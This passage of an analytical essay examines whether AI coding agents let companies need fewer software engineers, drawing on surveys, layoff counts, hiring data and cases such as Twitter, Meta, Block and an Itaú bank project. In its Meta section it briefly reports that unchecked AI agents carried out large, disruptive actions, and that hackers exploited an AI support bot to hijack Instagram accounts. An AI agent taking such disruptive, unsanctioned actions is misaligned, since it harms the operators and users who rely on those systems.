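A survey published by *Harvard Business Review* in January 2026 seems to contradict these results. Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan surveyed 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries and 32 industries, according to Return on AI Institute's *Thirty Times More Companies Cut Headcount Because They Are Anticipating AI Value* (2026). Cheapism dates the fieldwork to December 2025. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* reports that 21% had made large headcount cuts in anticipation of AI and another 39% had made low or moderate ones. Only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had put to use.

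The press release's "thirty times" comes from dividing 60% by 2%, which compares anticipatory cuts of any size with large cuts only. Comparing only large cuts gives a ratio of about ten. The report, as quoted in HCAMag's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential*, refers to "actual or planned" reductions, so some of the cuts counted in the 60% may not have happened yet. The institute that ran the survey also advises companies on getting value from AI, and it recommends the training and measurement that such advisers provide.

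The wording of the questions may partly explain why 60% of executives report cuts while over 90% of Yotzov and colleagues' respondents saw no effect on employment. Yotzov and colleagues asked about the effect of adopting AI, so an executive who dismissed people before adopting much of it could truthfully answer "none". The samples also differ. The central banks' panels include many small firms, and Baslandze and colleagues found that mainly large firms expect cuts. These differences probably don't explain the whole gap. Yotzov and colleagues' survey deserves more weight in estimating AI-related job cuts across the economy, because its panels aim to represent all firms and have tracked official employment figures well in the United States and Britain.

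Other surveys show how much the wording matters. In Chief Executive's *C-Suite Survey Finds AI Already Cutting Jobs At One-Third Of Companies*, 31% of companies said that using AI had already let them reduce headcount. The 2% figure counts only large cuts, so the two results are compatible. Tom's Hardware's *Executives are cutting jobs for an AI future that hasn't fully arrived* reports that 99% of chief executives surveyed by the consultancy Mercer expected AI and automation to cause at least some reduction within two years. Only 26% of the firms surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to reduce employment within three years.

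Companies have reasons to cut jobs before they see results from AI. Mark Ma, who wrote the Fortune article and studies AI announcements by American public companies, argues that managers who have spent heavily on AI need to show a return quickly, and that cutting jobs is a fast way to lower costs. Some companies in Ma's data laid people off first to free up money for AI.

When a company cuts jobs in anticipation of AI, the cut shows only what its executives expect AI to do, because the company can't yet know whether fewer people can do the same work.

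### How both groups can be right

If AI makes each engineer's work worth 50% more at a firm of 200 people, ten of them engineers, the firm gains the equivalent of five engineers, or 2.5% of its staff. If customers keep paying the same subscription, sales per employee don't change, so the chief executive can truthfully report no gain even though the engineers truthfully report a 50% gain.

The groups also differ in how much they use AI. The executives averaged 1.5 hours a week and American employees in a parallel survey about 1.8, far less than someone who works with agents all day. The surveys also cover different periods, since METR asked about March 2026 and Yotzov and colleagues asked about an earlier three-year period.

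Some of the engineers' gain may never reach the company. Windfall Trust's *Brief #11* suggests that Cadillac tasks may explain the gap between individual and aggregate gains better than measurement error does. The dashboard example shows how this can happen even when everyone judges their speed correctly.

The gap also appears within one person's answers. Baslandze and colleagues asked financial executives how much AI had changed revenue, employment and output per worker. Subtracting the change in employment from the change in revenue implies a productivity gain of 0.6% in 2025, but the same executives put the gain in output per worker at close to 1.8%. Baslandze and colleagues think revenue is lagging behind, and point out that the gain reported for 2025 matches the one implied for 2026. But the 2026 figure is the executives' forecast, so the match only shows that they expect revenue to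 catch up.

### What a better survey would ask

To learn how AI affects headcount, researchers should survey teams about work they did before they had agents. They could take ten tasks that a team finished then and ask how long each would take now, including review. This would exclude new work, such as dashboards that nobody would have built by hand.

Surveys should ask executives about engineers separately, and about decisions rather than impressions. They should ask how many engineers the company had before and after a cut, whether it still maintained the same products to the same standard, and whether the tools were in daily use when it made the cut. Questions about expected and actual gains should use the same size categories. Asking engineers and their managers at one company about the same month would also show how much of the disagreement comes from comparing different firms.

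METR recommends asking managers, or staff who study productivity, because they may judge value more impartially than the people doing the work. It also wants to question the same people repeatedly, so it can compare this year's forecasts with next year's answers.

The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, but METR considers this weak evidence, partly because the choice was hypothetical. Its most ambitious proposal is to repeat the question and then actually take AI away from some respondents for a month. Researchers could then observe a month without AI instead of relying on respondents to imagine one, though the people who value AI most would probably refuse to take part, as they did in METR's second trial.

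## What happened at companies that ran with few engineers or cut many

When a company runs with few engineers or cuts many of them, outsiders can see whether its product keeps working, gains features and earns money. These are observed results, whereas the people in METR's survey had to imagine a month without AI. But nobody can observe how the same company would have done with a different number of engineers, and several other things usually change at the same time, so the effect of headcount is hard to isolate.

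### WhatsApp and Instagram

WhatsApp, a messaging service, had 32 engineers when Facebook agreed to buy it in February 2014. It had more than 450 million active users, or about 14 million per engineer, and handled 50 billion messages a day, according to *WhatsApp Milestone*, a tribute by Sequoia Capital, which had invested in the company. Evans adds in *Whatsapp and $19bn* that WhatsApp users shared 500 million photos a day, almost certainly more than Facebook users did. The service was available more than 99.9% of the time, which allows up to about two hours of downtime a quarter. The 99.99% availability promised in Google's on-call example allows 13 minutes.

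WhatsApp's founders kept the product narrow and refused to add advertisements or games. People's phones already held their contacts, so WhatsApp didn't have to build a network of friends, and a phone number was enough to sign in. It also deleted messages from its servers after delivering them.

WhatsApp had little need for engineers to work on small revenue gains, as they do at businesses like Bing. It charged $1 a year after a free first year. Even if all 450 million users had paid, a 0.1% increase in revenue would have been worth only $450,000 a year. Its operating minimum was therefore probably much closer to its break-even headcount than at a company funded by advertising.

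Instagram's team was even smaller. High Scalability's *Instagram Architecture Update* lists two engineers in 2010, three in 2011 and five in 2012, with the equivalent of two and a half working on the servers. The photo-sharing app passed 30 million users in less than two years and reached 40 million ten days after its Android release.

Those engineers depended on many people outside the company. Instagram's first machine failed on launch day, when 25,000 people signed up, so the founders moved to computers rented from Amazon. They stored their data with open-source programs that others maintained. Mike Krieger, a co-founder, joked that the app was never more than two weeks from collapse and that new Amazon services kept rescuing it, according to Fortune (2015). A count of Instagram's staff leaves out the Amazon employees who built those services.

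Instagram had 13 employees and made no money when Facebook bought it in 2012, as Fortune (2016) reports. By October 2016 it had more than 400 employees and was promoting its growth in advertisers, according to another Fortune article (2016). The app also had many more users by then, but most of the thirtyfold increase in staff probably had little to do with keeping it running. The new staff would have included salespeople as well as engineers, and once Instagram sold advertising, additional employees could bring in more money than they cost.

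Both companies show that a handful of engineers could run a hugely popular product long before AI wrote code. But they are exceptional successes, and such comparisons rarely include apps that failed because they had only five engineers.

### Twitter after the cuts of 2022

Twitter, now called X, had about 7,500 employees when Elon Musk bought it in October 2022. In January 2023, CNBC counted about 1,300 active employees, including fewer than 550 full-time engineers, but Musk said there were about 2,300 employees, plus several thousand contractors (Nair, 2023, *Twitter's headcount reduced to 1,300 employees, report says*). The cut was 83% by CNBC's count and 69% by Musk's. These percentages cover all staff, and the share of engineers who left may have been different. Later in 2023, the reported number of employees was about 1,000, while Musk said it was 1,500, according to Fox Business' *Musk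 slashes Twitter down to about 1,000 employees*.

Musk began the cuts weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so AI coding agents played no part in them. Twitter is therefore a useful comparison for the AI-related layoffs of 2026.

The service kept running but broke more often. NetBlocks, which monitors internet outages, recorded at least four widespread outages in February 2023, compared with nine in all of 2022. That is more than five times the 2022 monthly rate, though one month is a short period to judge by. The outage counts come from *‘Sometimes things break’*, a New York Times report republished by Jordan News.

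Some of the outages show how the cuts mattered. On 8 February, an employee accidentally deleted data from a service that limits spam, and many people couldn't post. *Twitter's Wednesday outage was reportedly because an employee accidentally deleted data* (Prakash, 2023) reports that the team that could have fixed it had left in November. Engineers needed several hours to find the problem and restore a backup. In March, a faulty configuration change broke links, images and internal tools. Platformer's *How a single engineer brought down Twitter on Monday* reports that the project had only one reliability engineer and that the repair took all morning.

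The outages had other causes besides the layoffs. Musk had closed one of Twitter's three main data centres in December, and some employees blamed old, badly maintained code from before the takeover. In another February outage, an engineer skipped the usual step of testing a change on a small group of users. A larger staff would probably have repaired these faults faster, though it might not have prevented any of them.

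By 2026, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, described a core team of 30 engineers, two designers and a couple of product managers. Bier said in Entrepreneur's *Here’s What It Is Really Like to Report to Elon Musk* that a single feature at Facebook had as many engineers. Bier also compared X's 30 with Meta's 87,000, but Meta's figure covers the whole company, not one team. According to The Daily Star's *X runs on a team of 30, product head reveals*, Musk clarified that about 30 engineers from xAI, his AI company, worked on X's recommendations.

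Wayt reports in *The Twins Pushing Elon Musk’s Plans to Replace X Staff With Grok* that another engineering team at X, which built systems against spam and illegal content, shrank from over 100 people before the takeover to fewer than 20, and that X then laid off half of those. Musk wanted xAI's model, Grok, to replace as much of X's engineering systems as possible, so these later cuts, unlike the first ones, were related to AI.

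X's small team made some 30 product launches in about 13 months, according to The Next Web's *X’s head of product Nikita Bier is stepping down after a year*. But X also removed its "dim" colour theme because the team couldn't support more than two themes, as NDTV's *X Head Of Product Claims Company Operates With Skeleton Crew Of 30* reports. Though small, this loss shows how a company can get by with fewer engineers partly by maintaining less.

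Advertising revenue fell steeply. Twitter sold $4.5 billion of advertising in 2021. X sold $710 million in the first half of 2026, down from $870 million a year earlier, according to Techdirt's *SpaceX’s Earnings Show Elon Wiped Out Two-Thirds Of Twitter’s Ad Business*. At that rate, the 2026 total would be less than a third of the 2021 figure.

The loss of engineers does not explain most of this decline, since advertisers were already leaving within days of the takeover. Musk blamed activists for pressuring them, while critics pointed to a rise in hate speech and to Musk's own statements. Lower revenue also reduces the break-even headcount, because a 0.1% improvement is worth less than a third as much when sales have fallen by more than two-thirds. X might therefore be right to employ far fewer engineers than Twitter did, even if Twitter's larger staff had been paying for itself.

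X still had 550 million monthly users in March 2026 by its own count, although its use in the European Union fell by 15% in the second half of 2025, according to Social Media Today. Twitter evidently needed far fewer people to keep running than it employed in 2022, at least under an owner who would tolerate outages and had inherited a finished product. A website that stays online after a 40% cut in 2026 is therefore poor evidence that AI has taken over the work of the people who were cut.

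### Meta's Project OT

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, considered similarly deep cuts in some teams, this time because of AI. Reuters described the plan in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI*, based on internal documents and interviews with more than 20 people.

Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and other senior managers devised Project OT (Organization Transformation) at a retreat in January 2026. Under the plan, AI agents would do much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller groups would supervise them. In planning exercises, executives explored shrinking many teams by up to 60% through layoffs and transfers. One human-resources executive expected the layoffs to match or exceed the roughly 25% that Meta had cut three years earlier. Meta planned to make the changes in two waves, in May and November.

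The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* describes Meta's internal "AI-Native Playbook", under which "pods" of three to five people would replace product teams of 10 to 20 specialists. Engineers, designers and product managers would all have the title "builder", and a unit head would oversee 30 to 50 people without middle managers. The model came partly from AI startups that Meta's executives had visited in Asia. At least 11 units had adopted pods by June.

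On the night of 19 May, Zuckerberg called off planning for the November wave of layoffs. The next day Meta laid off about 8,000 people, 10% of its staff, and it moved another 7,000 into AI roles that week.

Meta confirmed the two waves and the 60% figure, but said the figure applied to scenarios for certain teams and that it never intended to cut 60% of its whole workforce. The scenarios always included moving people to other work, according to Politis's *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*.

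Internal posts gave four measures of what had happened as Meta's engineers used more AI.

| Measure | Change from a year earlier |
| --- | --- |
| Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure | +220% |
| Changes that reached users as new or improved features | +36% |
| Major technical and security incidents | +40% |
| Staff time spent resolving those incidents | +70% |

*220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features* (Cornelißen, 2026) attributes the first two figures to a post in early June by Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer. Meta declined to comment on the data.

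### How much Meta's figures can show

If code changes rose to 3.2 times their earlier number and features to 1.36 times, features per code change fell by 57.5%. This looks similar to what Demirer and colleagues found on GitHub, where releases increased less than code did.

However, the two counts cover different work. Suppose platform engineers used to make 1,000 changes a month, such as speeding up a database, and now make 3,200, while product engineers used to release 100 features a month and now release 136. Features per platform change have fallen by more than half. The extra platform work may have been padding, or it may have been useful in other ways. Meta wanted 65% of engineers to write more than three-quarters of their code with AI in the first half of 2026, and it tied performance reviews to what people achieved with AI, according to Particle.news' *Meta Accelerates AI Pivot With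 Training, Coding Targets and New 'Pod' Roles*.

The 36% rise in features is more relevant to headcount. If the number of engineers stayed constant during that rise, about 26% fewer could have produced the original number of features. A 60% cut would require a 150% rise.

But the number of engineers wasn't constant. Besides the layoffs of about 10%, Meta moved another 20% to 30% of the engineers on infrastructure and product teams to preparing data for AI training, according to Gergely in *The Pulse*. If the teams had achieved the whole 36% gain after losing 35% of their engineers, output per remaining engineer would have roughly doubled. But Bosworth posted the figures only about two weeks after the layoffs, so most of the period they cover probably came before the losses, and the true gain per engineer is likely to be nearer 36%.

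Falling morale makes the figures harder to interpret. The share of favourable answers in Meta's staff survey fell from 74% to 55%. Many employees believed they were training their replacements, partly because Meta was recording their keystrokes and mouse clicks to teach its agents. Some may have worked less carefully or spent their time looking for other jobs, which would make AI look less useful than it was. Others may have released minor features to look productive before the next round of cuts, which would make AI look more useful than it was.

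The incidents are easier to connect to AI, at least in part. Infrastructure teams reported signs of reliability problems in March, and according to an April post, unchecked agents were carrying out large, disruptive actions that people would be unlikely to take. Both warnings came before the layoffs. After May, the loss of people who knew the systems could have caused further incidents or made them slower to fix. In the best-known failure, in June, hackers used Meta's new AI support bot to take over prominent Instagram accounts. That was a flaw in a product that used AI, not evidence that engineers had too little time.

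Major incidents rose about as fast as new features, but each incident took about 21% more staff time (1.7 / 1.4 = 1.21). How much this offsets the gain in output depends on the share of time engineers used to spend on incidents, which Meta hasn't published. If it was 5%, it would now be 8.5%, and the increase would cancel only a small part of a 36% gain.

Cornelißen credits Meta with noticing the problem in its own data and stopping the second wave in time, but Reuters couldn't establish why Zuckerberg changed course, and Bosworth published the figures after the decision. Earlier data, the employees' revolt or investors' doubts about Meta's spending on AI may have influenced Zuckerberg. In July, he told staff that agents had improved more slowly over the previous four months than the company had expected, but that benefits should appear within three to six months.

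Meta dropped the most drastic plans, so it never tested whether teams could do the same work with 60% fewer people. Some teams did lose 30% to 40% of their people, and Gergely reports that they struggled with the workload. Meta had often moved engineers with essential knowledge of a system to data labelling, and it later let some reassigned engineers return. That suggests that Meta moved the wrong people or moved them too fast, but it doesn't rule out that a smaller team could have managed.

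Pods would also have had trouble covering on-call work. Gergely puts the minimum for a healthy rota at six engineers, close to Google's figures, but a pod has at most five people, some of them designers or product managers. Several pods could share a rota, but engineers would then have to repair code they didn't know. In a pod of three, if one person were on holiday and another were ill, the third would have to do everything.

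In its earlier layoffs, in 2022 and 2023, Meta dismissed about a quarter of its staff, but by 2025 it had hired enough people to return to its 2022 headcount. Someone who looked only at 2023 would have concluded too soon that Meta needed far fewer people.

### Block, Snap and Intuit

Block, which makes the payment services Square and Cash App, announced in February 2026 that it would lay off about 4,000 people, 40% of its staff. Its founder, Jack Dorsey, said AI was "enabling a new way of working" with smaller and flatter teams, and cited the improvement in models in late 2025.

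*Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* gives another explanation, which is that Block had more than tripled its headcount during the pandemic and was under severe financial pressure. If headcount tripled and then fell by 40%, it would still be 1.8 times its pre-pandemic level. Naoko Takeda, a data scientist on the Cash App team, turned down a 75% raise meant to keep her and wrote that she had seen "very limited gains in productivity" from AI.

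Takeda is one employee, and people who leave a company in anger may underrate its tools. But for output to stay the same after a 40% cut, the remaining staff would have to produce 67% more on average, across their whole job. Many of the 4,000 weren't engineers, so Block would have needed large gains in other work too. Chen and Stratton's data rule out an average rise of more than 12% in resolved issues after firms adopted agents. Block could be an exception, but Dorsey would need to show that the smaller staff released features and fixed faults at the old rate, without contractors hired to fill the gaps.

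Snap is weaker evidence for the effect of AI on headcount, given the investor's campaign and the cuts to its augmented reality division described earlier. Snap has also lost money in every full year since it went public in 2017, so it had reasons to cut costs long before coding agents existed.

Intuit, which sells tax and accounting software, announced about 3,000 job cuts in May 2026, alongside deals with Anthropic and OpenAI. News reports linked the cuts to the deals, but Intuit's chief executive said that "none of it had to do with AI". The company aimed the cuts at management layers and at jobs that mostly involved coordinating other people.

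The denial isn't conclusive either, because a chief executive who has just signed deals with AI companies may want to reassure the remaining staff. AI could also reduce the need for coordinators indirectly, by making teams smaller. But companies were removing management layers long before 2022, and that practice is enough to explain Intuit's cuts.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Narayanan and Kapoor regard such cases as AI washing, in which a company attributes job cuts to AI when other reasons explain them. They say they found the same mismatch in every story of AI-driven layoffs of software engineers that they examined. In one survey they cite, 59% of American hiring managers admitted to emphasising AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes, because it sounds better than saying the company is short of money.

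Executives may also believe what they say. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, argues that chief executives are especially likely to overrate AI because they can build a quick prototype with it but don't see the other 90% of the work needed to finish a product.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide software work into deciding what to build, executing it, and delivering the result. AI has shortened execution. They argue that the first and last stages are hard to automate for reasons that better models alone won't remove. For example, an agent could write a new refund system for Cash App in an afternoon, but people would still have to decide who qualifies for a refund and take responsibility if the system paid the wrong people.

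Narayanan and Kapoor's argument explains why a company can't dismiss 75% of its engineers when AI writes 75% of its code, but it doesn't show that the company needs as many engineers as before. If deciding and delivering take half of the effort and execution becomes almost instant, half as many engineers could do the old work. For the company to need the same number, demand for software would also have to grow, or deciding and delivering would have to take more time than they used to.

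Their evidence about layoffs has two weaknesses. First, finding another motive doesn't rule out AI. A company under financial pressure might cut 15% of its jobs without AI and 25% with it, in which case the pressure would explain the timing of the cuts and AI would explain part of their size. Second, they also say that AI affects employment mainly through slower hiring, because companies that dismiss people lose the knowledge that makes AI useful. If that is right, even finding no layoffs caused by AI would be weak evidence about how many engineers companies need.

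### One engineer in place of four

*One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes a project at Itaú Unibanco, a large Brazilian bank, to build a system that lets people without an account sign documents digitally. The bank had planned for four engineers to take 18 weeks. One engineer with AI agents finished the system's five features in nine weeks, in August and September 2025.

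The engineer used four agents. One broke the project into features and wrote down what users needed. Another read the project's nine code repositories and drafted detailed specifications, which the engineer refined. A third wrote the business rules while the engineer checked each piece, and a fourth independently handled routine work such as connections between services. The engineer accepted 90% of the AI-written code without structural changes. Testing before release found one defect, and the study reports none after release.

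The size of the gain depends on the comparison.

| Comparison | Gain in output per engineer |
| --- | --- |
| The plan of four engineers for 18 weeks | 8 times |
| The team's past pace of four or five features in 12 weeks | 5.3 to 6.7 times |
| The study's stated 51% fall in effort per "complexity point" | 2 times |

The last row is unreliable. The study says that effort fell from 8.93 hours per point to 2.2, which would be a fall of 75%, not 51%. At 2.2 hours each, the project's 890 points would have taken one person about 1,960 hours, or more than 200 hours a week. Elsewhere the study gives 2.2 points per hour, which fits a working week of about 45 hours, so it seems to have swapped the units. The points are also a weak measure, because an AI tool assigns them and gives more to work on the user interface than to equally hard work behind it.

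Even a fivefold gain would be far larger than anything in the controlled trials. The study attributes much of the gain to faster coordination rather than faster coding. Questions that used to wait days for a meeting with another specialist took the engineer minutes to settle with an agent. Agents also helped work out what to build, which counts against a strict version of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

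The rest of the study fits their argument well. Vague specifications produced unusable code, and the engineer could judge the output only because they had worked with the bank's systems for four years. Other people still did some of the delivery work, including an accessibility specialist who had to approve each feature. The engineer got through more work, but each piece still took 15 to 20 days from start to finish because it depended on such approvals.

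The engineer was also one of the researchers and would have known that the bank was watching the result. This was a single project, done by an unusually capable person using well-understood technology, and nine weeks is too short to show what maintenance will cost. On the other hand, the project used 2025 models, and Vilas Boas and colleagues say that work across several repositories has since become easier.

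They don't recommend one-person teams as a general model, because nobody else would understand the product if the engineer fell ill or resigned. They suggest two engineers who check each other's work, with a product specialist shared between several such pairs, though they haven't tested this. If each pair has a quarter of the specialist's time, the team is 2.25 people instead of four, a cut of 44%. They think larger teams remain worthwhile where the product is uncertain, mistakes are dangerous, or people have to be on call for years.

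### A hundred people and a thousand

Anthropic makes a broader claim, that companies of 100 people can increasingly match the output of companies with 1,000. The bank's project comes closest to supporting such a gain, but it covers nine weeks of one engineer's work, without the sales, support and on-call duties of a whole company.

A few successful small companies wouldn't prove Anthropic's claim, because small companies sometimes beat much larger ones before AI. WhatsApp had 32 engineers. Gergely points out that Myspace lost to Facebook with about 800 employees, twice as many as Facebook had. To test the claim, researchers would have to check whether companies of 100 now match larger rivals more often than they did ten years ago, with products of similar breadth and reliability. They would also have to count the work that small companies buy from others, as Instagram did from Amazon.

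A company can use small teams and still employ many engineers. Gergely mentions a human-resources startup with 70 engineers that assigns one engineer to each project and says this works well.

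## Layoff counts, hiring data and national accounts

Layoff counts and official statistics cover the whole economy rather than a handful of companies, but they have limits as evidence of whether employers need fewer engineers. Layoff counts depend on what employers say about their cuts, most employment figures don't separate engineers from other staff, and the value of much software in the national accounts depends on what its programmers are paid.

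### How Challenger counts AI job cuts

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, publishes a monthly count of the job cuts that American employers announce. Its researchers work from public statements and government filings, according to CFO Dive, and record the reason each employer gives. They have counted AI as a separate reason since 2023.

Employers cited AI in 21% of the job cuts they announced from January to November 2026 (142,393 of 692,510), according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). In the same months of 2025 they cited it in 54,694 cuts, under 5% of that year's total. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), published in October, gives a lower figure for 2026 but covers only January to July.

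Challenger doesn't check whether AI now does the work of the people who left. Two announcements described in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) for July show how it classifies job cuts. Visa attributed a 7% cut to an efficiency push in which AI would reshape work. Challenger therefore counted those jobs under AI, although Visa was describing the future. A Bronx hospital system eliminated 12 nursing jobs after adopting software from a company that advertises its AI tools. The nurses' union blamed AI and the hospital called that misleading, so Challenger put the jobs under "Technological Update (possibly AI)".

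Employers' choice of words can therefore change the total a great deal. In the first half of 2025, Challenger attributed about 20,000 cuts to technology, and employers had explicitly named AI in only 75 of them. By the end of the year the AI total was 54,836, while "technological update" stood at 20,219, hardly higher than in June. AI tools improved during those months, but not enough to explain such a rise in the AI total. Many employers had probably just started to say "AI" where they used to say "technology". Combined cuts in the two categories rose from about 20,000 in the first half of the year to about 55,000 in the second, a large but far more believable increase.

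The monthly figures also depend on a few big announcements. Employers attributed about 8,700 cuts to AI from August to October 2026, and then 20,992 in November alone. Technology firms announced 6,949 cuts that month for all reasons, according to Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, so at least 14,000 of the AI-related cuts were in other industries. Procter & Gamble, for example, named AI among its reasons for planning to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. A plan like that can add thousands of jobs to one month's count, even though the cuts would be spread over several years and may not happen.

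The 41% fall in total announced job cuts from 2025 to 2026 is poor evidence against an effect of AI, because more than half of it came from government, which had made unusually large cuts in 2025. Cuts at technology firms rose by 16%, to 178,450.

Challenger reports cuts by industry rather than by occupation, so its total doesn't show how many of the 142,393 jobs were held by engineers. The total is also small compared with ordinary turnover. In a typical month, 1.5 to 1.8 million American workers lose their jobs, according to figures in *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The cuts attributed to AI averaged about 13,000 a month in 2026, less than 1% of those job losses.

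### Reasons to name AI, and reasons not to

The research firm Oxford Economics suspects some companies of AI washing, or blaming layoffs on AI, because investors would rather hear about AI than about past overhiring, Lichtenberg reports. Peter Cappelli, a management professor, told Fortune that companies often say only that they expect AI to cover the work, because they think investors want to hear it. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* quotes an analyst at the research firm Forrester who asks companies planning such layoffs whether they have a tested AI application ready to take over the jobs. The analyst says that nine times out of ten they don't.

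Investors don't reliably reward companies for attributing job cuts to AI. A Financial Times analysis, reprinted in The Irish Times' *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts* (2026), found that share prices rose the next day after fewer than half of the past year's announcements. Companies that cited AI did almost 10% worse than the Nasdaq over the following 30 trading days. Mentioning AI may not have caused this, since many were software companies whose shares had already fallen because investors feared competition from AI. Executives may still expect citing AI to raise their share price.

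A company may also cut jobs "because of AI" to free up money to spend on AI. Atlassian, a software company, said that cutting 1,600 jobs would help it pay for further investment in AI. Such a cut belongs in a count of jobs lost because of AI, but it isn't evidence that the remaining engineers can do the same work.

Other incentives lead employers to leave AI out of the reasons they give for layoffs. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, says that naming AI can put off current and future employees, and that some companies don't want the press coverage. In the Bronx case, the union's contract would require the hospital to meet union leaders if AI had replaced the nurses, which gives the hospital a reason to deny it. The firm's total could therefore be too high or too low.

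### New York's checkbox

American employers must give advance notice of mass layoffs under the WARN Act (Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act) and similar state laws. Since March 2025, New York State's notice form has included a box for employers to tick if "technological innovation or automation", which includes AI, contributed to the layoffs. Employers that tick it must name the technology.

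More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year or so and none ticked the box, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). One company had ticked it by late May 2026. The state's labour department told Narayanan and Kapoor that it was Nespresso. Its notice covered 46 of the about 25,000 workers laid off in the period, or 0.2%.

The gap between 0.2% in New York and Challenger's 21% is too large for differences in dates and places alone to explain. Companies also have nearly opposite incentives in the two settings. Crediting AI in a press release may impress investors, but citing it on a labour department form gains a company nothing and may attract attention from regulators, unions or lawyers.

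The form is also unclear. National Law Review notes that New York never changed the law itself to match the form, so employers may wonder whether they have to answer. But *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) describes the box as mandatory. Employers may also not know what counts as automation, or whether AI has to be the only cause of a layoff.

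Many cuts to engineering teams don't require a notice. Under the rules that Gutstein and Uddin list, a mass layoff must affect at least 250 full-time employees, or at least 25 if they make up a third of the site's staff. A company with 100 people in a New York office could dismiss 30 of them without meeting either threshold.

The near absence of ticked boxes is thus weak evidence that AI caused no layoffs, but better evidence against the most dramatic claims. If AI had plainly replaced whole departments at dozens of companies, at least a few would probably have said so on a form with a direct question about it.

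More states are adding such questions. California's governor signed Senate Bill 951 on 30 September 2026. It requires extra disclosures when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, but leaves the size thresholds, 60-day notice period and penalties unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026). Because the requirement depends on what caused the layoff, a company under financial pressure could name that pressure instead. By December, three states had disclosure rules, according to Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026).

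Two bills introduced in New York in 2026 go further. One would require publicly traded companies and those with more than 100 employees to report each year on how AI affected their hiring, workforce and unfilled positions. This would produce much more useful data, because unfilled positions never appear in a layoff notice. The other would require notice before AI displaces workers, followed by 90 days of continued employment, equivalent pay or retraining, with penalties of up to $10,000 a day for wilful violations. That bill would protect workers better, but it would also give employers a much stronger reason to deny that AI was responsible.

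### Slower hiring

Suppose a company has 100 engineers, ten of whom leave every year. If AI lets the company do the same work with 90, it can go a year without replacing those who leave. Headcount then falls by 10% without the company announcing layoffs, filing a notice or adding to Challenger's total.

There is some evidence that companies do this. The research behind Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about slower hiring found that companies that adopted generative AI employed fewer junior staff than other companies, mainly because they hired fewer. Lisa Simon, chief economist at the workforce data company Revelio Labs, told the Financial Times that AI enables much of the decline in hiring because existing staff can do a little more. However, she does not find the big layoff announcements credible.

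Figures from SignalFire, a venture capital firm, suggest that engineers have fared better than their colleagues. They made up 55% of hiring at the largest technology companies in its 2026 report, up from 46% in 2019, according to Channel Dive. These companies may still have hired fewer engineers, because overall technology hiring was at only 75% of its pre-pandemic level. If that 75% also applies to the largest companies, then for every 100 people they hired in 2019, engineering hires fell from 46 to about 41 and other hires fell from 54 to about 34.

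| | Hired in 2019 | Hired in the 2026 report | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineers | 46 | 41 | −10% |
| Everyone else | 54 | 34 | −38% |
| Total | 100 | 75 | −25% |

The estimate for everyone else is close to SignalFire's own figures, which show falls of 39% for product managers and 48% for designers. If coding tools were the main cause of the slowdown, hiring should have fallen more for engineers than for people whose work the tools changed less. AI may still have reduced the hiring of engineers, while something else reduced other hiring more.

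Headcount can grow even when hiring falls. A company that loses 80 engineers a year and cuts its annual hiring from 150 to 135 still grows by 55 engineers a year, down from 70.

The total also combines very different trends by experience level. Entry-level hiring has fallen by 65% since 2019 at major technology companies and by over 75% at early-stage startups. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has found that entry-level hiring fell steeply in occupations exposed to AI. In the lab's 2025 study of payroll records, the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between late 2022 and July 2025, while the number of older developers held up.

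AI could well have this effect, because it does best at the small, well-specified tasks that companies used to give to beginners. But companies that are hiring cautiously for any reason may prefer experienced people, especially when layoffs have put many of them on the market. Oxford Economics also says there are more graduates than before. The Stanford researchers compared workers in jobs exposed to AI with other workers of the same age at the same company, and still found a gap among the young. Problems that affect everyone at a company equally can't explain that gap, but a downturn that hits junior technical jobs hardest could.

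The Yale Budget Lab, by contrast, found little difference in wages, job growth or hiring between occupations exposed to AI and others, according to The Irish Times. Both findings can be right, because young workers are a small part of any occupation, so a fall among them may hardly change the average.

If companies have stopped hiring beginners because of AI, they may be underestimating how many engineers they need. They can rely for years on senior staff who learned the work before 2022. When those people leave, there will be fewer trained engineers to replace them.

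### Interest rates, pandemic hiring and tax

Hiring of engineers began to fall in 2022, before AI could do much of their work. Three other changes happened at about the same time.

Companies hired very quickly in 2021 and 2022, as people spent more time online. Comparing today's hiring with the 2022 peak therefore exaggerates the effect of any later cause. SignalFire avoids most of this problem by comparing it with 2019 instead. But a company that hired too many people in 2021 may still have hired few in the years that followed.

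Interest rates rose from near zero in early 2022 to over 5% in mid-2023. Higher rates lower the break-even headcount, even if engineers are as productive as before, because a company pays its engineers now for software that earns money later. Suppose an engineer costs $200,000 and the resulting software brings in $220,000 two years later. At an interest rate of zero, hiring the engineer makes a profit of $20,000. At 5%, the future income is worth only about $199,500 today, so hiring the engineer loses about $500.

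American tax law also changed in 2022, when companies had to start spreading the deduction for domestic software development over five years and could deduct only a tenth of the cost in the first. A startup that took in $1 million in revenue and spent $1 million on engineers made no profit, but in the first year it had a taxable profit of $900,000 and owed $189,000 at the 21% federal rate. The burden shrank as deductions from earlier years built up, so it fell hardest on young and growing companies. A law passed in July 2025 restored the immediate deduction for work done in the United States.

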